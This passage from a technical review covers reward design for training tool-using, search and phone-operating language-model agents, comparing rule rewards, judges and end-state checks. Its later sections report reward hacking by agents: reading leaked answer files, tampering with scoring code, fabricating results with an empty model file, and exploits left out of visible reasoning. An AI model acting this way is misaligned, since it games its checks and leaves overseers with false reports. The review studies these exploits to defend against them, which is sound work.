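The overlap reward did best in every row, and Qian and colleagues conclude that finer credit makes training more effective. Its advantage over the all-or-nothing reward was 9.5 points for the weakest model, 8.2 for the next and only 1.6 for the strongest. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this pattern is what we would expect from GRPO. If a policy gets a call exactly right 2% of the time, only about 8% of groups of four will contain both a success and a failure, and the policy learns nothing from the rest under exact match. At a success rate of 50%, about 88% of groups will contain both.

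The breakdown of the scores complicates this explanation. On synthetic single-turn requests, which test whether the model writes the right call, Qwen2.5-1.5B did almost as well after all-or-nothing training (76.44%) as after overlap training (77.96%). But after all-or-nothing training it correctly handled only 12.24% of requests that none of the available tools could serve, compared with 56.44% after overlap training. It also scored much lower on requests from real users, probably because that part of the leaderboard includes some that no available tool could serve.

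So the stricter reward made the 1.5B model call tools when it shouldn't, and it isn't obvious why credit for near misses would prevent that. Llama-3.2-3B showed the opposite pattern, with its accuracy on the synthetic calls dropping from 74.38% to 52.00% while its ability to recognise unsuitable tools barely changed. The two models' overall scores fell by similar amounts, but apparently for different reasons.

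Qian and colleagues also tested the correctness score's range of −3 to 3. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, the range matters only relative to the format score, which stays between 0 and 1. A narrower range of −1 to 1 gave format more weight, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy dropped from 46.20% to 39.47%. The two larger models each lost less than two points.

### A study that favours all-or-nothing

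Zhang, Dong and colleagues give the opposite advice in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*. Their reward is 1 if the output has its reasoning and tool call in the required tags and the call matches the reference completely, and 0 otherwise. The program first parses each call into a dictionary, which pairs parameter names with values, so a call that lists the destination before the origin still matches. A call with "3 November 2026" doesn't match, because the program still compares the values exactly.

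Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and its 14-billion-parameter version on about 70,000 cleaned examples from two of the collections that Qian and colleagues used. They compared four rewards on the 7B model. Two of these gave outputs that failed overall 0.2 for the reasoning format, and one of those two also gave 0.2 for the right tool name. The "Live" column covers real users' requests, and "Non-Live" covers synthetic ones.

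| Reward | Non-Live | Live | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 89.25 | 80.38 | 84.82 |
| All or nothing, no reasoning format required | 87.63 | 76.24 | 81.94 |
| Partial credit for format | 87.83 | 79.64 | 83.74 |
| Partial credit for format and tool name | 88.54 | 76.61 | 82.58 |

The all-or-nothing reward beat the two partial rewards by 1.1 and 2.2 points on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to reduced reward hacking, since a policy that earns credit for formatting or a partial match may not learn to get the rest of the call right. This is plausible, but they don't report how often each policy wrote a well-formatted call with the wrong arguments, or any other measure of reward hacking. Requiring the reasoning format made a bigger difference than giving either kind of partial credit.

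### Why the two studies disagree

The two teams mean different things by partial credit. Qian and colleagues reward every correct parameter value, so the flight call with one wrong value earns 2.8 and a call with three wrong values earns 0.4. Zhang and colleagues' partial reward gives both calls 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rewards the format and tool name, which are the easiest parts of a call, and ignores improvement in the parameter values, which models get wrong most often. Their result is evidence against rewarding the easy parts, but they never tested partial credit for parameter values.

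Their partial credit may also have had little effect on much of the training. If all four rollouts in a group have the right format and tool name, the failures earn 0.4 and the successes earn 1, which GRPO rescales to the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1. The partial credit changes the update only when some rollouts get the format or the tool name wrong. This should be fairly uncommon for a model that scored 76.95 on the benchmark before training, at least once it has learned the required format. Zhang and colleagues report one score for each reward and no repeated runs, so some of the 2.2-point gap could be chance.

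Qian and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward differs slightly from Zhang and colleagues' because it still adds a separate format score, so a wrong call in the right format earns more than a wrong call in the wrong format. In a group with no correct calls, the policy can learn only format.

The two studies also measured different abilities. Both used BFCL, but Zhang and colleagues mainly tested single-turn requests that need a tool. Their average leaves out multi-turn tasks and the separate test of recognising unsuitable tools, which is where Qwen2.5-1.5B lost most under the strict reward. On synthetic single-turn calls, the type of test both studies share, that model lost only 1.5 points.

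For a policy that already gets a fair share of calls exactly right, the evidence favours an all-or-nothing reward, mostly because it is simpler and can't reinforce a near miss. For a policy that rarely succeeds, credit for parameter values is worth trying, preferably only when the tool name is right. A developer can check which case applies by sampling a few hundred groups from the untrained policy and counting how many contain both successes and failures. The credit could also change during training. *MATCH* (2026) describes a method, Tool-Zero, that adjusts the strictness of such a reward between stages. No study has yet compared overlap and all-or-nothing rewards on the same data across a range of model sizes including 7B and above.

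### Running the output instead of comparing it

Both rewards need a correct call for every step of every training example. For one of its baselines, *SpaceTools* (2025), a study of models that use tools to reason about space, took these calls from tool-using conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. It split each conversation with T turns into T examples and rewarded the policy for matching Claude's call at each turn. The tools never run during this training, which reduces the compute needed. But the policy gets no reward for a different sequence of calls that would have worked just as well. For example, an assistant might look up the traveller's loyalty number before or after searching for flights, but only one order matches the reference.

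Running the calls avoids this if the program compares the final state of the system with the desired state. BFCL scores multi-turn tasks by checking states and responses, and single-turn calls by comparing their structure with the reference. In experiments by Qian and colleagues, training with rewards for matching single steps to a reference transferred poorly to the multi-turn tasks. Their three smaller models stayed below 4%, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.25% to 18.12%. Qian and colleagues didn't train a model with a final-state reward, so it isn't clear how much of the weakness comes from the reward and how much from model size.

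Database queries are well suited to rewards based on execution. In text-to-SQL tasks, a model translates a question into SQL, the standard database query language. Suppose the question is which customers placed more than one order in 2025. One correct query groups the orders by customer and keeps the groups with at least two. Another joins the table of orders to itself and finds pairs of different orders from the same customer. The two queries share few words, so string comparison rejects one of them, but both return the same list of customers. An execution reward runs the policy's query and the reference query on the same database and gives 1 if the results agree.

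A wrong query can also match the reference query's result on one database by accident. If every order in the test database dates from 2025, a query without the necessary year filter still returns the right customers and earns the full reward. Running both queries on several databases with different contents makes this less likely. The comparison should usually ignore row order, but not when the question asks for the ten largest orders from highest to lowest.

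Partial credit for SQL has the same problem as partial credit for tool calls. If any query that runs without an error earns some reward, which might help early in training, the policy can earn that reward every time with a query that returns the number 1. The reward for a matching result would have to be large and frequent enough for the policy to learn the real task instead.

Structured extraction, in which a model reads a document and fills in a fixed set of fields, usually produces nothing that can be executed. For an invoice, the fields might be the supplier, the total, the due date and a short description of the goods. A rule can compare the total and the due date after converting them to a standard form. The supplier's name needs a list of accepted variants, and the description may need a judge, since "24 office chairs" and "two dozen chairs for the office" describe the same goods.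 Scoring each field separately allows the judge to be used only where rules are inadequate. All-or-nothing credit becomes harsher as the number of fields grows. With twenty fields and an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, only about 36% of outputs would be perfect.

### Bugs in the rules

A rule reward is software, and a policy can learn to exploit its bugs as readily as it exploits a judge's mistakes. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested for such bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. He wrote a careless checker and a strict one for each of three tasks (arithmetic, tool calls and short programs) and ran both on the same outputs.

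The careless tool-call checker only checked for the required parameter names. In each of ten runs, Ray gave it 500 wrong calls to toy tools for scheduling events, sending email and searching. It accepted 86.9% of them on average, while the strict checker accepted none. Ray then added the missing checks one at a time.

| Checks in place | Wrong calls accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required parameter names are present | 437 |
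| and the tool name is right | 374 |
| and the argument values are right | 187 |
| and there are no extra parameters | 124 |
| and no parameter appears twice | 62 |
| and the output contains only the call | 0 |

The percentages depend on which mistakes Ray chose to generate, so they don't predict how often a policy would make them. The list is useful because it shows bugs that are easy to overlook. For example, tool calls are usually written in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields, and the same name can appear twice. If the flight call includes `date` twice, once with 3 November and once with 3 December, many parsers silently keep the last value. The checker could then approve one date while the airline's software, written in another language, books the other. A checker that parses calls into dictionaries, as Zhang and colleagues' does, can miss this unless it looks for duplicates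 before parsing.

Ray's strict checker was also tested on a set of tool calls that contained no correct ones, so a checker that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. In one test, he gave 80 of the wrong calls to jsonschema, an open-source program that checks whether data have the required fields and types. It accepted none, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the result doesn't show whether it can recognise a well-formed call with the wrong content. Ray acknowledges this and warns that excessive strictness can reject valid outputs. A developer who copies his method should therefore include correct calls in many variations, such as reordered parameters and optional fields left at their default values.

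To see whether training could find the bugs, Ray used two very simple optimisers that chose among fixed templates using only the reward as feedback. On arithmetic, one of them reached an average reward of 0.967 from the careless checker, but only 15.4% of its answers passed the strict one. For tool calls, a random search found an exploit within two attempts in 98 of 100 trials. However, the templates already included the exploits, and Ray didn't train a language model. A real policy would have to produce the flawed call by chance before the reward could reinforce it. Still, the fuzzing needed no special hardware and took very little effort compared with a failed training run.

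### Judging calls without a reference

Judges become more attractive when no reference call exists, for example when a developer has thousands of real requests but nobody has written down the correct calls. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) introduces FC-RewardBench to test how well judges and reward models recognize correct calls. The benchmark contains 1,500 requests from BFCL, each with one correct and one incorrect call. A judge or reward model has to prefer the correct one, so guessing would score 50%.

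Agarwal and colleagues tested six large language models as judges and eight reward models that do well on general conversation. All six judges scored above 80%. The reward models' results were inconsistent and generally lower, which suggests that training on people's preferences between chat responses doesn't teach a model much about arguments and parameter types. They then trained their own reward models, also called ToolRM, on 180,000 pairs of correct and incorrect calls. The versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters scored highest, and the 1.5-billion version beat GPT-OSS-120B, a judge about 80 times its size.

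The wrong calls in the benchmark also show how little a schema check could do alone. A schema lists the parameters that a tool accepts, their types and which of them are required. Of the 1,500 wrong calls, 650 had an incorrect value, 403 the wrong function name and 245 the wrong number of calls. Only 124 had the errors that a schema check reliably detects, which are missing required parameters, wrong types, unexpected parameters and bad output format. Even if the check also caught every wrong function name because none were in the list of tools, it would identify at most about a third of the wrong calls, not counting those with values that the schema explicitly forbids. In most of the remaining pairs, it would accept both calls and so could not be used to choose between them.

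Exact match would score 100% on this benchmark, but only because Agarwal and colleagues labelled a call as wrong if it differed from the reference. They labelled ToolRM's training data the same way. If a harmless variation such as "3 November 2026" appeared in those data, ToolRM was trained to score it as incorrect. A judge trained on a rule's labels can score calls for new requests, but it can't learn from those labels which ones were mistaken.

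The wrong calls may also be easier to recognise than those of a strong policy, since 687 of the 1,500 came from two versions of a model with only half a billion parameters. *ToolRM: Towards Agentic Tool-Use Reward Modeling* (2025), a separate paper with the same short title, built a harder benchmark from multi-turn tasks and took its wrong calls from seven leading models. Its reward models, with four and eight billion parameters, improved accuracy by up to 17.94% after training on 30,000 pairs.

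### Did the reward model improve tool use?

Agarwal and colleagues tested ToolRM mainly by having it pick the highest-scoring of 32 answers a model wrote to each request. On five benchmarks other than BFCL, this raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 39.5% to 64.38%, slightly above what a model 50 times larger achieved with a single answer. The gain was smaller for stronger models. On BFCL, the 14B version of ToolRM raised Qwen3-1.7B from 55.74% to 61.05% but Qwen3-32B only from 69.19% to 70.61%.

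Selection made some results worse. An eight-billion-parameter model specialised in tool calls fell from 67% to 61.62% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. On single-turn tasks, ToolRM cut Qwen3-1.7B's total errors from 742 to 573 but increased unnecessary calls from 185 to 210. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that ToolRM tends to prefer some call over none, even when no tool fits the request, although its training data included 10,000 examples of such requests.

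ToolRM was also useful for choosing training examples. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 16,000 examples raised its average score from 54.0% to 61.0%. Fine-tuning it on the 8,000 examples that ToolRM scored highest raised the average to 62.5%, compared with 58.4% for a random 8,000.

None of these experiments used ToolRM as a reward in reinforcement learning, which is a harder test because the policy could learn to produce whatever calls ToolRM overrates. For example, ToolRM tends to favour unnecessary calls, so a policy could raise its reward by calling a tool more often. Lin, Shi and colleagues, in *ToolPRM*, trained a reward model to score each decision within a call, such as the choice of function and the value of each argument. It predicted correctness better than models that score whole calls, but they did not use it to train a policy either, only to guide the search for an answer.

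### When a judge adds information

A judge can improve on a structured check only if it has information that the check ignores. For an airport code, a customer number or a yes-or-no setting, a trusted reference value contains everything needed to score the call, so any disagreement between the judge and the check is the judge's mistake. This is true of many parameters in ordinary tool calls, including most of those in the flight booking.

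In a call to an email tool, the `recipient` has one correct value, but many different `body` texts would be good, and exact match would reject nearly all of them. The rule should therefore check the recipient, and the judge should read only the body. If the judge scored the whole call, the policy might be rewarded for a persuasive message sent to the wrong person.

A judge also adds information when there is no reference, since a schema check can't detect a wrong but well-formed value. A developer can write references for a sample of requests and use them to check the judge during training.

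Calls that don't match the reference but might still be valid are the hardest to score. A hybrid verifier would send them to a judge, and whether that helps depends on how many are correct. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct calls and 5% of wrong ones. If 300 of every 1,000 calls rejected by exact match are correct, the judge accepts 285 of them along with 35 wrong ones. If only 20 are correct, it accepts 19 of them along with 49 wrong ones. A developer can estimate how many are correct by reading 100 rejected calls before adding the judge.

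## How should agents that search the web or operate software be rewarded?

An agent can often reach the same result in several ways, so developers usually score only the result. A search agent's result is a short written answer, which a rule or a judge can compare with a stored answer. When an agent operates a phone or a computer, the result is a change in the software, such as a new calendar entry, and the reward procedure must first check whether the change happened.

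### Exact match and word overlap

Search agents commonly train on one of two rule rewards. In both, a program first converts the answers to lower case and removes punctuation. Exact match then rewards only an answer that is identical to one of the accepted references. Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of words in the policy's answer that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of words in the reference that appear in the answer. Suppose the question is "Who was the US president at the end of 2009?" and the reference is "Barack Obama". The judge's scores are illustrative.

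| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match | Judge with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Barack Obama was president in 2009 | 2/6 | 2/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Michelle Obama | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Barack Michelle Obama | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

F1 gives the correct sentence the same score as the answer naming the wrong Obama, exact match gives both zero, and only the judge gives them different scores. F1 can also reward hedging. A policy with no basis for choosing between the two Obamas earns an F1 of 0.8 by running their names together, but would average only 0.75 by picking one at random.

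F1's partial credit also differs from partial credit for a tool call. A call with two of three parameters correct is closer to working than a call with one, but "Michelle Obama" is no closer to the right answer than "George Bush". If half of a GRPO group gives each answer, the "Michelle Obama" rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the policy learns to repeat them.

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, compared F1 with a Gemini model's verdicts on 1,176 answers and found that F1 gave credit to some wrong answers and none to some correct ones. "June 3, 1943" scored 0.67 when the correct date was 2 June 1943, while "Trojans" scored zero against "the Trojan side" and "56,000" scored zero against "56000". In the last case, the program probably replaced the comma with a space, since deleting it would have produced a match.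 As with mathematics checkers, a small change to the code would fix some of these false negatives.

### Training search agents on each reward

Wan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer factual questions using Google search and a web page reader, with up to ten turns per rollout. They compared two rewards under the same GRPO training. One was F1, and the other was the verdict of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a cheap judge that compared each answer with the reference. They ran each version three times and tested on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks, with the larger Gemini-2.5-Flash grading the answers.

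Training with the judge produced a clearly better policy than training with F1, but Wan and colleagues show this gain only as a learning curve. Their F1-trained policy answered 61.4% of the test questions correctly and their final policy 71.1%. The final policy also had a different training algorithm and better training questions, and it was allowed to recover from malformed tool calls during the test. That recovery added 1.2 percentage points, so the judge contributed some part of the remaining 8.5.

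A judge also marked the tests, so the F1-trained policy didn't lose points just for its wording. The two Gemini models could still share a weakness that the policy learned to exploit. Wan and colleagues also trained a policy with GPT-5-Nano, a cheap OpenAI model, as the judge. It did about as well under Gemini's marking, which makes such exploitation less likely. On ordinary answers, the two Gemini models agreed 97.6% of the time. In the 28 cases where they disagreed, the cheap model was wrong 15 times and the larger one 13 times, so a more expensive judge would have made little difference here.

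In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared exact-match and F1 rewards using Search-R1, an established method for training a model to alternate between searching and reasoning. They trained the policies with PPO, and each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives average scores over seven question-answering benchmarks, multiplied by 100.

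| Training reward | 7B, marked by exact match | 7B, marked by F1 | 3B, marked by exact match | 3B, marked by F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

Training on F1 gave worse results than training on exact match, even when performance was measured by F1. The F1-trained policy also wrote slightly longer answers, averaging 2.85 tokens against 2.42 over the first 250 steps. An otherwise correct answer with an unnecessary word loses only part of the reward under F1 but all of it under exact match.

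The larger problem was that training on F1 collapsed. The policy stopped answering many questions, so its overall score dropped sharply, although its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues fixed this by subtracting 0.1 from the reward when the policy gave no answer and another 0.1 when it never searched. Both policies then finished ahead of the ones trained on exact match.

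Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to a missing answer and a wrong answer both earning zero, so the policy takes the easier option. This can't be the whole explanation, because exact match also gives both zero, and training on it didn't collapse. Under F1, many wrong answers earn something, which should make the policy less likely to leave out an answer. The collapse may have depended on details of the PPO training. It isn't inevitable with F1, since Wan and colleagues' F1-trained policy still answered most questions correctly. They also tried a small bonus for giving an answer even if it was wrong, but it made almost no difference, perhaps because their policy wasn't already avoiding answers.

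Xu and colleagues also didn't add the penalties to exact match, so their results don't show that F1 is the better reward once the policy has to answer. Together, the two teams' results favour both exact match and a cheap judge over plain F1. But neither team trained the same policy on all three rewards, so their results don't show how much a judge adds to exact match. A hybrid verifier with exact match as its rule seems a reasonable choice until someone runs that comparison.

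Small tests can also mislead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training search agents, describes a four-billion-parameter agent that seemed to match seven-billion-parameter ones on a small validation set, but larger tests with 500 questions showed that it did not. Even with 500 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about four points either way, which is more than most of the differences between the rewards Xu and colleagues tested. Most of their benchmarks have more than 500 questions, but results also vary by chance from one training run to another.

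### Good answers and bad searches

A reward for the final answer gives the policy little information about its searches. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with exact match as the only reward and found faulty searching in 23.4% of its rollouts. In those rollouts, the policy answered without searching, repeated a query, or sent a malformed or empty one.

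Rollouts with these faults gave the right answer 19.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the others. The gap was wider for a 7B model. Some of the gap may reflect difficulty, since a policy is more likely to repeat itself when a question is hard. But the 3B model's faulty rollouts also retrieved text containing the answer less often, 43.2% of the time compared with 64.5% for the rest.

Wang and colleagues then divided training into two stages. In the first, the reward was 1 if the retrieved text contained a reference answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the policy answered. In the second, the policy was rewarded when its answer exactly matched a reference answer. The share of rollouts with faulty searches fell to 7.0%, and the 3B and 7B models beat strong baselines trained only on final answers by 8.0% and 5.6% in accuracy.

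The retrieval reward is another simple rule, and it works best when the answer is distinctive. If the answer is "Luther Gulick", a passage that contains it is probably relevant, but almost any page contains "2", so the policy could earn the reward for that answer with a careless search. Penalties for unnecessary searches are an alternative, but they can discourage useful ones.

### Why a log can hide the result

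For software agents, the judge usually reads a log of the rollout, which contains the agent's actions and either screenshots or text descriptions of each screen. Suppose the assistant from the flight example fills in the booking form on the airline's website, clicks "Confirm" and sees a blank page. The log doesn't show whether the booking went through. A stronger judge wouldn't help, because the evidence is on a page the assistant never opened.

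*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to take two photos. The screenshots show the camera app but not the saved photos, so even a person couldn't tell from them whether the agent had succeeded. Screenshots taken at fixed intervals can also miss a brief message or change. Giving a judge more of the log often improves its accuracy only slightly. In Dai and colleagues' tests, the trained reward model from WebRL, a system for training web agents, correctly judged whether the agent had completed its task 85.8% of the time from the last screen alone and 86.9% from the full log.

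An agent's own summary is worse evidence, because training rewards the policy for leaving out its failures. The final screen isn't reliable either. *SmartSnap* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent might fill in a table correctly and then return to the home page, which shows nothing about the table.

### Judges that look for themselves

ProRe uses a second agent to check the result. When the policy finishes, a general language model works out what should now be true and writes a task to check it, such as finding any photos taken in the last few minutes. The second agent, the evaluator, carries out this task on the same phone, then summarises what the policy appeared to do and what its own check found. The general model compares the two accounts and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

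Checking whether a task was done is usually easier than doing it. For example, to see whether a file has moved, an agent only has to open the right folder. On three phone benchmarks, the evaluator completed 64% to 67% of its checking tasks but only 27.5% to 53.6% of the original tasks. The checks also took about half as many steps.

On more than 3,000 rollouts, ProRe's verdicts agreed with the benchmarks' checks 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best log-reading judge. Accuracy understates the difference between the judges when an agent rarely succeeds. One agent, UI-TARS, completed 7.9% of its tasks on one benchmark, so a judge that marked every attempt as failed would have been right 92.1% of the time. The best log-reading judges reached 93.9%, 1.8 points higher. The F1 score for detecting successes combines precision and recall, and it ignores correctly identified failures.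 ProRe's F1 score was 66.7, and the best log-reading judge's was 25.0.

Dai and colleagues also tested the parts of the system separately. The figures below are percentages of all rollouts in that test.

| System | Correct verdicts | Failures rewarded | Successes not rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the log only | 88.8 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| Adds simple checking tasks | 89.5 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Full system, one round of checks | 93.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
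| Full system, repeated checks | 94.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Simple checks removed two-thirds of the false positives but more than doubled the false negatives, probably because the evaluator often failed to find evidence of tasks that the policy had completed. Carefully written checking tasks and a structured comparison of the two accounts fixed most of this problem. The gain also depended on the models used. With GPT-4o instead of Gemini-2.5-Pro as the general model, accuracy fell to 85.0%, below that of the best log-reading judge on the same agent.

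Each ProRe verdict cost about six cents. Cai and colleagues' training run, described below, had about 11,500 rollouts, so judging a run of that size with ProRe would cost about $700, plus the time on simulated phones. Dai and colleagues used ProRe only to choose among an agent's repeated attempts, not to train a policy, so it isn't known whether a policy could learn to mislead the evaluator, for example by leaving a file with the expected name but the wrong contents.

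### An agent that submits its own evidence

*SmartSnap* has the policy collect evidence of its own success. After finishing a task, the policy can take extra actions to produce proof, such as opening the list of transactions to show that a new expense is there. It then selects a few moments from its log by number, and a program copies the corresponding actions and screens for the judge, so the policy can't rewrite them.

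The judge, DeepSeek-R1, evaluates this evidence three times and counts the task as completed if at least two verdicts are positive. Its instructions are to assume that anything the evidence doesn't show didn't happen. The agent receives 0.2 for relevant evidence, even if it proves that the agent failed, and another 0.8 for a completed task. Badly formatted output carries a penalty of 1.

Cai and colleagues trained on 726 phone tasks and tested on 138 others from AndroidLab, a benchmark of everyday phone apps. They first fine-tuned each policy on examples from stronger models and then used reinforcement learning.

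| Policy | Prompting only | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.3% | 30.2% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added 0.3 to 9.4 points, and the policies increasingly overfitted the small set of training tasks. Cai and colleagues didn't train the same policies with a judge that read the full log, so the results don't show how much the selected evidence helped. Another language model assigned the test scores by reading full logs, the method *SmartSnap* criticises as unreliable.

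The design also has a weakness that ProRe avoids. The policy can choose a misleading screenshot, though it can't forge one. If the task is to turn Wi-Fi off and the policy does so but later turns it on again by accident, the earlier screenshot still appears to prove success. A developer could reduce this risk by having the program add the final state to whatever the policy submits.

Long research reports create a similar need for evidence, because a judge can't check medical or scientific claims beyond its knowledge. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to search for sources before choosing the better of two long answers. It chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for a judge trained on the same data without tools. Giving search tools to a judge without this training helped much less, raising Claude Opus 4.1's accuracy from 58.3% to 63.2%.

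However, the test favoured the new judge, because the judge's training data had been made in the same way as the test. For each question, Hu and colleagues had a model write one answer with a source document and one without it, and labelled the answer written with the document as better. On two established benchmarks built differently, the judge averaged 78.5%, almost the same as the 78.1% of a judge without tools. Hu and colleagues used the judge to select answers and training examples. Like ProRe, it still needs to be tested as a reward during reinforcement learning.

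### How agents exploit rule-scored environments

A program can check the outcome directly by inspecting files or test results, but a software agent may be able to access that program too. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models released in 2024 and 2025 on data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction. Each agent could run commands and read and write files. The tasks could be solved honestly, and the instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring.

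Thaman sorted the exploits into six categories:

| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Takes the answer from a nearby file that isn't part of the task |
| Tampering | Changes the scoring code, its settings or protected files |
| Sequence manipulation | Skips required steps and makes up their results |
| Proxy gaming | Satisfies a shallow check, for example with a valid but nearly empty file |
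| Special-casing | Handles the visible tests without solving the general problem |
| Denial of evaluation | Crashes or stalls the scorer to avoid a bad result |

Sequence manipulation accounted for 31% of the exploits and leakage for 24%. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the submission checker, found that the checker never loaded the model, and submitted made-up accuracy figures with an empty model file.

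Each task came in a standard version and a harder one. The harder version had more data, stricter limits or misleading extra files, but offered the same opportunities to cheat. The table shows the share of runs with an exploit for some of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
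| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, although the increases for models that started near zero are too small to be conclusive individually. A developer who tests an environment only with easy tasks may therefore miss exploits that appear when tasks are hard to complete honestly. Task success is also not a reliable way to predict exploits, since OpenAI's o3 had the second-highest success rate on the standard tasks and the second-highest exploit rate.

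DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were trained from the same base model, so the difference between them is suggestive. R1-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning on rule rewards, while Thaman describes V3's training as mainly supervised fine-tuning. But R1-Zero also lacked the training that teaches a chat model to follow a user's intentions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of adding rule rewards from the effect of leaving out the other training. The benchmark also tests only finished models, so it doesn't show how their behavior developed.

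It does show what a policy might try during training, where GRPO would strongly reinforce a rare exploit that earned a reward.

Better-protected environments reduced cheating. Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring code, checked intermediate steps and varied their outputs. The exploit rate across all models and tasks fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). The most effective measure, stricter protection of the scoring process, cut exploits by 41.5% on its own.

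Reading the agents' reasoning is a weaker defence. In 72% of exploits by models whose reasoning was visible, the agent explained what it was doing, often describing it as a sensible way to save time. A monitor that looked only for such explanations would miss the other 28%.

### What an end-state check can replace

When a program can read the final state directly, a judge isn't needed to decide whether the task succeeded. If the task is to book a flight, the program should check the new booking and compare the rest of the airline's database with a copy from before the rollout, because an agent that books the right flight but cancels another passenger's ticket has failed the task.

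Writing such checks takes work. AndroidWorld and WindowsAgentArena, two benchmarks for software agents, each needed more than a hundred hand-written checks. The effort is easier to justify when many tasks share a check, as when one program verifies thousands of bookings with different names, routes and dates. On a live website, where the developer can't read the database, the closest substitute is an evaluator agent that opens the list of bookings, but it has the same kinds of errors and costs as other judges.

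If the stored state includes free text, such as the body of an email, a judge should score only the free text, as with tool calls.

An end-state check can't show how the agent obtained a result. In one of Thaman's log-analysis tasks, o3 found the correct identifiers in a file meant for the scorer and copied them. Because the output was correct, even a stricter comparison would have accepted it. The developer could have prevented this by hiding the file, but only if they had known about the leak. A judge can help find such leaks by reading a sample of high-reward logs, and its verdict doesn't have to be part of the reward at that stage.

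## How many wrong rewards can training tolerate?

A policy can learn from surprisingly unreliable rewards if the mistakes are random. Mistakes that follow a pattern do much more damage, because the policy can learn the pattern. A scorer's overall error rate doesn't show whether its mistakes are random.

### Reversing test results at random

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to write short Python programs for MBPP, a collection of basic programming problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed, or −0.25 if the response had no code block. During training, the researchers reversed some test results, turning passes into failures and failures into passes. They evaluated the model on 90 other problems using the real results.

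For each group of 16 rollouts, the main experiment randomly reversed either all the test results or none. The table gives the average score at two fixed points late in training, with four to six runs per setting. The policy scored 0.487 before training.

| Groups reversed | Late score | Difference from clean run (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
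| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The measured loss stayed within about one point with up to 20% of the groups reversed and was about two points at 30%. The true loss could be larger. The confidence interval at 20% extends to a loss of almost three points, and it accounts only for variation between training runs, not for the choice of the 90 problems. With half the groups reversed, the average score fell to 0.355, below the untrained model's, and the runs differed widely.

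### Why reversing a whole group does limited harm

GRPO's formula explains most of this tolerance. Suppose a group has rewards rᵢ with mean m and standard deviation s, so that each advantage is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m)/s. Reversing every test result changes each reward to 1 − rᵢ and the mean to 1 − m, and leaves the standard deviation as it was. The new advantage is

A′ᵢ = ((1 − rᵢ) − (1 − m)) / s = −(rᵢ − m) / s = −Aᵢ

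If the reversal happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

E[A′ᵢ] = (1 − p)Aᵢ + p(−Aᵢ) = (1 − 2p)Aᵢ

In the train example, the one correct rollout out of four had an advantage of +1.73. With a 20% chance of reversal, its average advantage is 0.6 × 1.73 ≈ +1.04, so training still reinforces it, but more weakly. The average reaches zero when the chance of reversal is 50%, and above that training would reinforce failure.

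The formula describes only the average push on the policy. Plesner and colleagues point out that the simple scaling can fail because of GRPO's clipping or the optimiser, which adjusts each step using earlier ones. They also left the penalty for missing code unchanged, so a group containing a response without code doesn't reverse exactly. Even with half the groups reversed, the policy could still learn to produce a code block, and some of the improvement at lower noise rates may have come from this rather than better programming.

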